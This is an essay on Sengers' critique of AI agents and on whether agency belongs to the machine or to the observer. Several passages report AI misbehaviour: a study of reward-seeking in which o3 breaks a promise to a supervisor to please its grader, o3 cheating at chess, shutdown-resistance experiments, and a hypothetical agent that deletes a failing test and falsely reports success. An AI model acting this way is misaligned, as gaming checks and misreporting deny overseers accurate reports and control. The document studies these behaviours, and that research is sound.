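# Phoebe Sengers' critique of AI agents and the debate over AI agency and anthropomorphism

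## What Sengers argued about AI agents, and who has taken it up

Phoebe Sengers is a computer scientist and cultural theorist who, as a doctoral student in the 1990s, built artificial agents and criticised how her field built them. In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a program that people treat as perceiving its surroundings and acting in them towards goals. Sengers argued that whether something counts as an agent depends partly on how an observer reads it. She also argued that an agent's design carries assumptions, mostly unnoticed, from its makers' culture about what a person is. She said designers should aim to make agents legible, so that people watching an agent can tell what it is doing and why.

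These claims bear on a dispute about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Researchers disagree about whether a system has agency and intentions or whether people read them into it. They also disagree about anthropomorphism, the habit of describing a non-human thing as if it had human traits. Sengers wrote about agents before these systems existed, so it takes a separate argument to apply each of her claims to them.

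Sengers developed these claims over about eight years. Sengers (1996) told the history of AI as a patient's case history in *Fabricated Subjects*, a polemic released online that May, and urged the field to drop the idea of the "autonomous agent" altogether. Sengers (1998) gave the argument its full form in *Anti-Boxology*, her thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, which she submitted to the computer science department and to a programme in literary and cultural theory. Joseph Bates chaired the committee, and Sengers worked in his Oz Project, a group interested in "believable agents", characters meant to convey a personality that an artist had chosen.

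Sengers put the case to readers in the humanities in *Practices for a Machine Culture* (1999). Her 2004 essay, *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents*, condensed the thesis and drew published replies from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and from Michael Mateas, an AI researcher and artist who had also worked in the Oz Project.

### Agents then and now

In the 1990s, the word "agent" was used for many kinds of programs. Sengers' examples include programs that traded stocks or patrolled nuclear reactors, simulated animals, and characters in interactive stories. All of them carried out complex activity without a person or another program intervening. Nobody could agree on a stricter definition. Formal definitions tended either to exclude cats and insects or to include toasters and thermometers, and under the looser ones "agent" was just a fashionable word for "program".

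Sengers set aside the question of which programs really are agents. Her thesis treats agenthood as "a metaphor we apply to computational entities" when we want to think of them as we think of living creatures. The metaphor draws a designer's attention to features such as being self-contained or having a place in some local environment, and it encourages users to see a friendly creature where they might otherwise see a complicated mechanism. It may also, she noted, appeal to funders. These reasons explain why people use the word, but not whether it fits some programs better than others. Sengers called the metaphor "sometimes-useful", which does not settle that question.

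Builders who model their programs on living things have to decide what living things are like, and AI researchers had split over this question. Sengers called the older and larger tradition classical AI. Its researchers built agents around symbols, planning and rational problem-solving. An early example, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, worked through a puzzle in logical steps from its statement to its solution. Newell later defined agents as rational, meaning that they choose the actions they believe will serve their goals. Classical programs did well at chess but badly at seeing, finding their way around a room or keeping up a routine. A smaller camp, known as alternative or behaviour-based AI, broke away over those failures. Its best-known figure, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, wanted machines that reacted directly to their surroundings without an elaborate internal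 picture of them.

The two camps also divided agents differently. Classical teams built vision, language and planning as separate faculties and hoped to join them later. Alternative teams built whole activities, such as hunting, sleeping or fighting, each with all the perception and movement it needed. Sengers pointed out that both had trouble combining the parts. A classical agent might say a word that it could not understand when it heard it. A behaviour-based agent might sleep when it ought to fight, or try to do both at once. Brooks himself considered combining more than about a dozen behaviours an open problem. Sengers called the resulting incoherence "schizophrenia", borrowing from cultural theory as well as psychiatry, and blamed it on atomization, her word for breaking an agent into modules that interact very little.

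An LLM agent of 2026 belongs to neither camp. It is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and stored notes, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Its behaviours come from training, first on huge amounts of text and then on examples and feedback, rather than from designers writing each one. It takes instructions and writes plans in words, and it refers to itself as "I". Designers in the 1990s had to work hard to make a cartoon creature or a can on wheels look as if it meant to do something. A language model's output already looks intentional, and the harder problem is to find out how far to believe that appearance.

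### The postulates of socially situated AI

Sengers did not stop at criticism. She proposed a method, socially situated AI, that takes an idea from the alternative camp and pushes it further than that camp wanted to go. Alternative researchers insisted that nobody can understand an agent apart from its environment, but the environment they had in mind was physical. Sengers quoted one of them, Tim Smithers, who wished to use the word "agent" without its suggestions of intention and purpose, which he called "baggage". In her view the baggage was part of the environment too, along with the metaphors researchers think in, the money that pays for some projects and not for others, and the expectations of users. Sengers set the method out in three postulates, which she had already published in nearly the same words in 1996:

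1. Nobody can evaluate an agent except in relation to its environment, and the environment includes its creators and its observers as well as the objects it deals with.
2. Design should concentrate on how the agent interacts with its physical and social surroundings, and should take explicit account of what its designers, its audience and the designers' scientific peers each want from it.
3. An agent is a representation. It reflects its makers' understanding of what it is to be mechanical and human at once, to be intelligent, to be alive.

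Sengers took the first postulate, the boldest of them, to mean that agents are not intelligent "in and of themselves", but only relative to a system for building and judging them, which includes a project's aims, internal politics and funding. (The Office of Naval Research helped to pay for her own thesis.) This claim is much stronger than the familiar point that test results depend on the test. People invented temperature scales too, but temperature itself is not a matter of interpretation. To conclude that intelligence does not exist apart from the standards people set for it, one needs a reason to think that it differs from temperature. Sengers does not give that reason at this point, because she offers the postulates as commitments that frame research.

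The other two are less demanding and lead more directly to something one can build. Sengers suggested thinking of an agent as a communication from a designer to an audience, an idea she had called "agent-as-interface" in 1996. The designer of an artificial cat, for example, has ideas about what the cat does and why, and the cat succeeds to the extent that viewers pick up those ideas. In her thesis, she extended this beyond entertainment to office robots and automated flight systems, whose actions have to make sense to the people working alongside them. She tried to build agents this way with an agent architecture called the Expressivator.

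She also allowed that engineers with no patience for cultural theory could doubt her argument and still use its rule of thumb, which is that if an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent, they should look at the social setting in which people make and watch it.

Sengers' approach follows that of Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) argued that technical researchers should examine their own assumptions and use what they find to build differently. He suggested that when they keep hitting the same obstacle, they should consider that it may be a symptom of a deep confusion in the field's ideas. They would then diagnose the confusion, rework the ideas, build again, and learn from the next obstacle. Sengers drew a three-step recipe from his work: find the metaphor underlying a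 technical field, think of its opposite, and build on that. In her own argument, the obstacle was that agents' behaviours did not cohere, the underlying metaphor was autonomy, and she replaced it with communication.

Agre's experience is also a reason not to expect too much from a change of metaphor. He and David Chapman worked on Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising instead of making plans. Some years later, Agre saw that Pengi still used a view of its world from above, as if from an infinite distance, just as conventional programs did. He had set out to escape this assumption but had reintroduced it through the diagrams. He gave up on the idea of a clean break and came to think that even radical criticism leads to small, gradual technical changes.

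### Mateas's question

If the postulates are about communication between makers and audiences, it is not obvious why they should be about agents at all. In *Michael Mateas responds*, Mateas (2004) asked Sengers what would change if "agent" were replaced with "AI system". His own practice, which he called Expressive AI, treats AI as a medium for art. One of its products, *Terminal Time*, generates ideologically slanted documentary histories in response to audience feedback. It is certainly AI and addresses an audience, but calling it an agent would make the word meaningless. This raises the question of whether the postulates resulted from an argument about autonomy or were a general framework that Sengers happened to have tried out on agents.

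Sengers (2004), in *Phoebe Sengers responds in turn*, replied that the postulates do hold for AI systems in general. They hold for computational systems of any kind, she added, at which point they become the postulates of human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers. Agents were a useful test because theorists describe them as fully independent of their creators and audience, so that this was where practitioners were least likely to accept the postulates. She allowed that "Socially Situated Agent Design" might have been a better name. By then she had moved on to avatars and to household appliances that make people more aware of their environment, and she reported that three generalised postulates had kept proving useful there:

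1. People need to evaluate a system in relation to the social and cultural environment that shapes it and that it affects, as well as within its own technical frame.
2. Systems encode culturally specific assumptions, which have material effects on how the system behaves and which users feel.
3. Responsible design therefore means choosing with care which cultural assumptions to build into the machine.

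This version is easier to defend and to apply to a language model, since it doesn't depend on how the system came to have its assumptions. It is also much weaker, because it drops the claims that the system is a representation and that it is not intelligent in itself. The list is equally true of a spreadsheet, so it cannot explain what is distinctive about calling a program an agent, which requires the earlier argument about metaphor.

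Mateas and Sengers also differed over what a critical technical practice requires. Mateas saw three disciplines in each good example, which in his own case were art, AI and cultural theory. Sengers thought two could be enough, provided one of them brought a critical perspective to the technical work. She also dropped Agre's condition that the inquiry must begin from a technical problem. An artist or a designer could begin from a philosophical problem and still arrive at a critical technical practice.

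### Who cites the agent work

Blackwell (2025) writes in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity* that Agre's prescription has been widely adopted, especially in human-computer interaction (HCI). Sengers also moved into HCI, which complicates any account of her influence. A citation to her name may refer to her work on agents or to later design research such as "Reflective Design" (2005), which she wrote with Kirsten Boehner, Shay David and Joseph Kaye, so readers have to check the reference lists to see which work is cited.

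Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025) cite Sengers' work on agents in *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, but the citation is poor evidence that anyone in present-day machine learning is using her claims about agents. They studied the menstrual tracker Clue, a fitness app and the Oura ring to find out what the models inside them assume about the human body. They credit Sengers and co-authors with a proposal for critical design that invites researchers to reflect on the centres and margins of design practice. For this they cite *Practices for a Machine Culture*, the 1999 article on agents, which has a single author and a different subject. "Reflective Design", the next item in their reference list, fits the description much better, so they most likely cited the wrong entry by mistake. They cite the 1999 article once more, among several sources of methods for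 critical technical practice.

Zhu and colleagues' findings are still close to Sengers' argument. Clue predicts a user's next period from data on the last 12 cycles, though its makers do not disclose the algorithm. It suggests that people whose cycles vary might want to switch the predictions off, and it recommends hiding irregular cycles from the data. Yet in a study of 267,209 people in the United States, 22 per cent had irregular cycles. The model is built on an assumption about what a normal body does that does not fit a large minority of users, much as Sengers' second generalised postulate would predict. However, Zhu and colleagues took their method from Agre and from the theorist Karen Barad, so the resemblance does not show that Sengers influenced them.

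Blackwell, writing about language models, comes even closer to Sengers' position. He worked as an AI engineer while Agre was at MIT, and he applies Agre's programme to the current AI boom. He writes that large language models are "representations of what it means to be human", as much as painting or sculpture is, which is very nearly Sengers' third postulate. He is scathing about "agentic AI", which he describes as a proposal to treat prompts to a language model as program instructions, and he fears that it could give totalitarians more power under an appearance of statistical consensus. Yet he cites none of Sengers' work on agents. The only item by her in his reference list is "Reflective HCI", a short 2004 workshop paper with Paul Dourish, Janet Finlay and Peter Wright. Since Blackwell and Sengers both start from Agre, it is quite possible that they reached the same idea independently.

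Two reference lists are too small a sample to show that the agent work has gone unread. Sengers has continued to use Agre's method. In 2016 she, Vera Khovanskaya and Maria Bezaitis published a reinterpretation of critical technical practice. Zhu and colleagues describe this work as recovering "lost" ideas from the history of machine learning. In 2024 she and three co-authors applied the approach to research on computer networks, asking how disciplines and institutions shape that research's effect on society.

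## Whether agency belongs to the machine or to the observer's reading

Sengers treated agenthood as a metaphor partly because strict definitions of an agent had failed. That failure is weaker evidence for locating agency in the observer's reading than it may seem. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, yet baldness is a fact about his head. How well a metaphor fits also depends on the thing it describes, and calling the heart a pump is more accurate than calling it a furnace because of what the heart does. If the word "agent" helps people predict a chess program but not a toaster, some difference between the two machines presumably explains why.

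On the attribution view, agency is something observers ascribe to a system in a social setting. On the property view, it is a feature of the system itself, and observers can be right or wrong about it.

### Agency as a status people grant

*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of the attribution view. It takes up a distinction that Jeffrey Bradshaw drew in a 1997 introduction to software agents. An ascriptive account treats agency as something the observer attributes, so one person's intelligent agent may be another person's dumb program. A descriptive account lists attributes, such as autonomy, that make something an agent. Bradshaw observed that many agent researchers found descriptive accounts more acceptable.

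Timaite and Castelle think those researchers chose poor definitions of agency. They tabulate six definitions from between 1993 and 1997, including one by the software researcher Pattie Maes and one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. They score each against N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman's account from linguistic anthropology, which divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, shape it to a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns how others respond, whether by praising or blaming, recognising a right to act, or insisting on a duty. All six definitions include control and purpose, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes anticipation or any part of accountability, since he expected agents to return favours. The other five treat agency as belonging wholly to the individual agent.

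Timaite and Castelle argue that any definition of agency must include accountability. They cite languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can show whether a speaker regards someone as the active party in an event, and an experiment in which only some of the people who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent. They conclude that it is nonsense to speak of AI models having "increasing agency", as several papers on AI ethics do. They add that such talk is convenient for companies, because developers can blame the model if the public comes to see it as responsible. Timaite and Castelle would rather have regulators license AI agents for limited kinds of work, much as California has granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars.

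Their survey covers the years when Sengers was writing and discusses Brooks and Smithers, as she did, but does not cite her. Timaite and Castelle reached a similar but more radical position through sociology and anthropology. Sengers offered the metaphor as a tool that designers can use when it helps, whereas Timaite and Castelle treat agency as closer to a legal or social standing, which people can confer and take away.

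The argument works better for accountability than for flexibility, because nobody can be accountable without someone to answer to. But one can test whether a system can anticipate a person's reaction, and the result will not change when a regulator grants or withdraws a licence.

Timaite and Castelle also rely on a distinction between true and false attributions that a pure attribution view does not allow. They compare researchers who look for deceptive intent in language models to Azande witch-doctors, who used divination to find out who had caused a misfortune. The comparison is a criticism only if the diviners were wrong. If a person caused a misfortune whenever the community said so, the Azande would have been right about their witches. The warning about blame doesn't depend on any of this. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite even though the dog plainly has aims of its own, and a company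 could be liable for its model in the same way.

### Choosing a frame first

A different argument for observer-dependence comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They start from four conditions, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal.

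They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice. A person holding a stick can count as one system or as a person plus a tool. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables the investigator includes in a causal model. A program with a fixed response to each situation counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

The argument about goals rests on a mathematical result from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. If the reward is zero at every step, the total is zero whatever the system does. Every behaviour is then optimal, so observation can never rule out a reward that is always zero. In a less trivial example, the behaviour of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. To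 exclude empty goals, an investigator needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

This result still leaves much about agency objective. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the track, but once someone specifies the reference frame, they can't choose the speed. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for choosing one would be defensible, which would be pointless if all frames were equally good. They present their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They don't cite Sengers, and their view only partly resembles hers, because their frames consist of technical commitments while hers consist of culture and institutions.

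They add that an investigator who only watches behaviour cannot determine the reward, but one who intervenes can learn more about it.

### Goals as something one can measure

The property view is most convincing when it uses that exception. If a system really has goals and beliefs, they should predict what it does in situations nobody has observed yet, and changing a belief should change the behaviour in the direction the goal implies. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

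The researchers wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek high ratings from its grader, the automated process that scores its output, instead of doing what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. A hand-picked transcript like this proves little. Most of the time the two tendencies can't be told apart, because they produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

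Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A language model expanded each description into thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, and the researchers trained a copy of the model under study on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents covered only what the authorities wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Most of the style choices were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks.

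The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

R is the rate at which feature f appears in the model's code, G is the grader, and D is the other authority. A model that ignores both has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the grader has a positive gap. The team added the second authority because in early trials, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, so it adopted the style. Setting two authorities against each other removes that ambiguity.

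The team first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority every time on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little.

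In the most telling test, which was about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completed tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set these were reversed.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
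|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so the change was that it became honest once it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

This difference between the two copies of the late model is hard to explain if agency exists only in the observer's reading. Both copies faced the same task, and an observer can count broken promises without attributing a mind to either. Someone who thought the model had the goal of pleasing its grader would have predicted the difference, while someone who thought it simply honest or simply dishonest would not have.

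Højmark and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. It comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. They had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the recipe had failed. Training on the documents could also have changed more than the intended belief. And they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, not of the model everywhere, so in Abel and colleagues' terms, they measured something real within a fixed frame.

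### When an attribution is earned

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to combine parts of both views. He held that people can explain a thing by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and he called the last of these the intentional stance. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) illustrates it with a chainsaw. Normally, people only need to know its function, which is that pulling the cord makes the chain turn. When it fails, its owner may say that it doesn't want to start, but only for lack of a simpler explanation. Physics and function are usually not enough to predict what people and animals will do, so we predict their behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

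A stricter version, interpretationism, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use it to assess the rival view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier. A page photocopied by accident still refers to Shakespeare, because a chain of causes links it to an author who meant him. Lederman and Mahowald show that much new text from a language model could borrow its meaning in a similar way. But models also seem to invent names for newly created things, and those names have no earlier use to borrow meaning from. The library view can accommodate these cases only by becoming more complicated and less predictive. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the cases are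 evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence.

The question then depends on what counts as a good explanation. Sengers remarked in a footnote to her thesis that AI researchers can always redescribe irrational behaviour as the rational pursuit of perverse goals, so that a person who harms himself is described as rationally trying to do so. This resembles the result about zero reward. An explanation that would fit any behaviour is not a good one, so anyone who attributes agency to a system should state in advance what the system will not do.

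Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that AI researchers have often skipped that step. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they criticize research on "scheming", in which a model supposedly pursues unwanted goals covertly and strategically. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and the field was thrilled. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. Nim's famous sixteen-sign sentence was a jumble of requests for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it.

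Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdote in scheming research, along with missing controls, vague theory and loose talk of what models want. One study found that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is cheating, but the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves. Other experimenters tell a model to finish a job no matter what and also to shut down, then report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers there too, the shutdown result is less alarming.

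Summerfield and colleagues also object to the language of intention. A model can play many roles, they argue, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed any wish to hurt people. But if a model nearly always plays the same character for its users, that character's apparent aims are a good guide to how it will behave with them, whatever is true of the underlying model. Some topics also can't be discussed without such language. Strategic deception, for example, means trying to make someone believe what one doesn't believe oneself. They accept roughly that definition, and ask researchers to show that the model represents the facts accurately while giving a false account of them. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence these words require. A year later, an experiment by Højmark and colleagues provided much of what Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, since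 it defined its target and compared opposed conditions.

### A deleted test

Suppose a programmer asks an LLM agent to fix a bug so that all of a project's automated tests pass. One test keeps failing. The agent deletes it, runs the rest, and reports that the bug is fixed and every test passes.

On the attribution view, what matters is who has to answer for the deleted tests. The programmer may say that the agent cheated, while her manager may say that the company bought a defective tool. Timaite and Castelle would ask who gains from the first description. If the inquiry ends with "the agent cheated," nobody asks why the developer sold a product that could delete tests unsupervised. That worry is sensible, but it doesn't help the programmer predict what the agent will do next.

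On the property view, "cheated" covers several different hypotheses. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might learn a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any general drive to please its grader. The agent might also have thought, wrongly, that the programmer no longer needed the test. A contrast like theirs would separate these explanations, at least in clean cases:

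| Why the agent deleted the test | It learns that the grader penalises deletion and users welcome it | It learns that users want every test kept and the grader rewards deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit of removing failing tests | Deletes | Deletes |
| A goal of pleasing the grader | Keeps | Deletes |
| A mistake about what users want | Deletes | Keeps |

The false report needs a separate test of whether the agent believed it. If the agent then writes code that relies on the faulty function, it may have believed the report. If it carefully works around the fault, it probably knew about the fault and misreported it.

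An interpretationist would accept whichever row predicted best and say that the goal is simply whatever makes that row predict well. She would reject the explanation that the agent "wanted the test gone", because it fits the deletion perfectly but predicts nothing else.

### What could remain in dispute

When two competent engineers have all of these results and still disagree about what the agent was after, there is often a further fact to find. One may think that the agent values approval for its own sake, and the other that it seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. The measure that Højmark and colleagues use does not separate these, because both kinds of model follow the grader while the grader is watching. Their behaviour would differ when approval stopped serving the other aim. That situation may be hard to stage, but the difference is not a matter of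 interpretation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives close to reward-seeking as comparably or more plausible, and as carrying different risks, so these motives must lead to different behaviour in some situations.

The engineers can also look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they suppressed this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

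The question is harder when a system's behaviour doesn't fit a single goal. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please users. It did so on short programming tasks but slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. They attribute this to incomplete training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. One engineer could therefore say that the model aims to please users but has learned to do so imperfectly, while the other could say that it aims to please the grader but has picked up a different habit for short tasks. They could agree on every measured rate and every prediction. Further experiments would show more exactly when the model favours users and when it favours the grader, but might never show which of them it aims to please. If so, the engineers are choosing how to summarise the machine. Sengers describes agenthood as a way of framing a program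 that people adopt because the framing is useful, and that would be literally true of their choice.

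## The ideas of a self built into agent designs

Sengers argued that an agent design is also a theory of what a person is, in the sense that whoever picks the program's parts has to decide which features of a person or an animal matter. She thought this choice was similar to the one engineers make when they disagree about how to summarise a finished agent's goal, but that it comes earlier, when a designer decides what to build. In her thesis, she invites readers from the humanities to draw an agent of their own. She shows them two joke diagrams, one based on Kant and one on Freud, then an empty box with a warning that anything they do not specify will not exist. She expects most of them to give up, which an AI researcher can't do because a program must have parts.

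### Theories of the person

Classical researchers treated a person as essentially a reasoner. Newell described an agent as a set of actions, a set of goals and a body, and meant this to cover people as well as computers. By that definition, someone who acts irrationally is a defective agent. Sengers linked this picture to Descartes, who derived his own existence from the fact that he thinks. Alternative researchers assumed a self that has a body, depends on its situation and has competing drives. Brooks's robots contained many loosely connected systems, each acting to control part of the body in response to sensor input. Sengers linked this to a later idea in cultural theory that a person's unity and rationality are mostly superficial.

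A resemblance between a robot and a philosophy doesn't show that one came from the other. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970, sensed its surroundings, built an internal model of them, decided what to do and then did it. One round could take more than an hour, so even an engineer with no views about the self had good reason to drop the internal model. Sengers accepted that technical experience and background philosophy were intertwined, and she had some direct evidence that the philosophy had an influence. The title of Brooks's position paper, "Elephants Don't Play Chess", is an argument about what living creatures are like.

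Sengers aims her carpet example at designers who think they have no such theory. Some alternative researchers believed they had kept culture out of their programs by avoiding symbols, the labelled tokens such as "belief" that classical programs manipulate. Sengers imagines a robot that converts its camera image into one of two signals. One triggers a walk suited to carpets, and the other a walk suited to other floors. The code has no variable called "on-carpet", but the designer must have sorted floors into carpeted and uncarpeted, so the robot still contains the category.

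The example shows that a designer's categories can enter a program unlabelled. If someone puts the robot on a lawn, it will treat the grass as one of its two kinds of floor. The example is less convincing as evidence of cultural influence, because carpet does grip a foot differently from tile, and a designer from any culture might have learned this from seeing the robot fall. Sengers also mentions behaviours called "beg" and "play fetch", which support her argument better because they describe a dog as its owner sees it.

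### How an agent comes apart

Sorting of this kind also underlies the incoherence that Sengers blamed on atomization. To build an artificial dog, a designer watches real dogs, or thinks about them, and picks out behaviours such as eating, sleeping and playing fetch. This list already simplifies what dogs do, since a real dog falls asleep gradually and much of its behaviour has no name. The team then builds each behaviour separately, with as little communication between them as possible, to keep the program simple enough to write.

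While the agent runs, it repeatedly selects the behaviour that best suits the moment. In a system by the researcher Bruce Blumberg, each behaviour calculates a score for how appropriate it is, and roughly speaking, the one with the highest score controls the body. When a different behaviour scores highest, the agent switches to it abruptly, because nobody has built a transition between the two.

Observers notice an agent's leaps between behaviours because they divide up activity much as the designer did. They can tell that a dog was fetching and is now asleep, but not how the two are connected, so they see a set of routines instead of one animal. Making each behaviour clearer makes this worse. Sengers thought that the leaps made by Blumberg's dog, Silas, were more jarring because each behaviour was so easy to recognise. Other designs, including Agre and Chapman's Pengi, choose single actions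 instead of whole behaviours. This avoids the leaps, but an action that made sense in one routine can then appear in the middle of another.

In 1992 Sengers was one of 13 people who built the Woggles, small emotional creatures that played with each other and with a human user. Individual behaviours, such as dancing or moping, were a pleasure to watch, but combining them was "a nightmare". A Woggle startled awake might go through its next several activities with its eyes shut, and others got stuck switching back and forth between two behaviours. With a deadline coming, the team allowed only one major behaviour at a time and reset the body at each switch, which helped but did not eliminate the problems. Bryan Loyall, who helped create the underlying architecture, attributed many of the failures to a bug in how it handled conflicting goals. Sengers replied that a debugged version still had substantial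 problems.

She concluded that the agents' incoherence was "a direct and inevitable result of atomization", but that programmers could not do without atomization. They divide large systems into modules because nobody can write or debug one in which everything depends on everything else.

"Inevitable" is too strong. Sengers likens atomization to turning an analogue signal into a digital one, but listeners hear no gaps in a digital recording, even though it cuts sound into tens of thousands of slices a second. Division is noticeable when the pieces are large, each means something by itself, and nothing connects them. Sengers' remedy, the Expressivator, kept separate behaviours and added transitions between them, so she can't have thought that division alone was enough to cause the problem.

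### The factory and the hospital

In *Fabricated Subjects*, Sengers argued that the two camps ran into the same trouble, despite their different ideas of the person, because they shared a method: choose something in the world to reproduce, list its properties, write a rational procedure for each property, then put the procedures together and assume that this reproduces the original. She traced this method to the factory. Craftworkers had made whole articles in their own way. Factory owners split the work into steps, standardised them and eventually gave many of them to machines. Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" extended this to workers' movements, which its practitioners studied to find the "one best way" to do each job. Output rose, but the work wore out people's bodies and left them deeply bored, because it used a few of their abilities and ignored the rest. Sengers saw the same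 loss in an agent that can only pick one item from a fixed list.

Her other parallel began with a week in 1991 when she was treated for depression in a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. She later told Suchman that the story of the Patient, an artificial character she had built, was her own. Sengers left the hospital thinking that the more closely the staff monitored and categorised patients' experience, the less of it they understood. She found support for this view in R. D. Laing, a leading figure in antipsychiatry, a movement against mainstream psychiatry in the 1960s and 1970s. Laing held that doctors who reduce a patient to a list of symptoms make the patient incomprehensible. He and Aaron Esterson described a woman who believed that other people controlled her thoughts. Her parents kept telling her that they knew better than she did what she was thinking. Knowing this made her delusion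 easier to understand, though Sengers notes that understanding a delusion does not cure it.

Sengers uses "schizophrenia" to mean the breakdown of a self that its surroundings treat as a collection of parts. She took this sense from antipsychiatry and from cultural theorists such as Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who applied the word to life in industrial society. She did not use it as a medical diagnosis, and she wrote that she did not mean to make light of patients' suffering.

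The analogy is still open to objection. It turns a serious illness into a figure of speech for bad software. Sengers also acknowledges that schizophrenia is more common among relatives of people who have it, even when they grow up apart, so it can't simply be a product of how families and doctors treat someone. The analogy also fails at the point most important to her argument. A patient exists independently of a doctor's list of symptoms, so a better description can recover the person. But a programmer who describes a dog as a list of behaviours then builds something from that list, so there may be no whole animal to recover.

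### What language models changed

Brooks's difficulty with combining more than a dozen behaviours no longer limits the field. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, describes LLM agents that reorganise their own memory, start other agents and work through subgoals without supervision. One of them, called Tom, wrote Wikipedia articles. When the site's editors blocked it as a bot, it published a blog post arguing that Wikipedia's rules assume a person who has standing and persists from one session to the next. Tom did not need separately built modules for writing articles and objecting to the editors' decision.

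Sengers' diagnosis has held up better than her forecast. She blamed the problem on building behaviours in isolation, and language models fit her view. A single network produces all of a model's behaviours, and it has learned the transitions between them from text in which people move from one activity to the next. But she also thought the problem could not be solved within the AI frameworks of the time and needed a radically new perspective, which she hoped to find in the humanities. Engineers mostly overcame it by training larger networks on more text.

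Sengers warned that giving up atomization would mean giving up code that people could understand, and this happened with language models. A Woggle's programmer could look up the behaviour called "sleep", but nobody can find a language model's behaviours by reading its billions of weights.

### Where the assumptions enter now

If nobody writes an agent's behaviours by hand, a culture's ideas about persons can still enter in at least three other ways, through the text a model learns from, the preferences people express when they rate its answers, and the descriptions that developers or users write of the character it should have. Sengers studied hand-built agents, so applying her argument to any of these extends it.

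A model trained on philosophy, novels and forum arguments learns many theories of the person, including the Cartesian self, along with most of the criticisms of it. It is therefore more useful to ask which theory later training makes the model's default than which theory the model contains.

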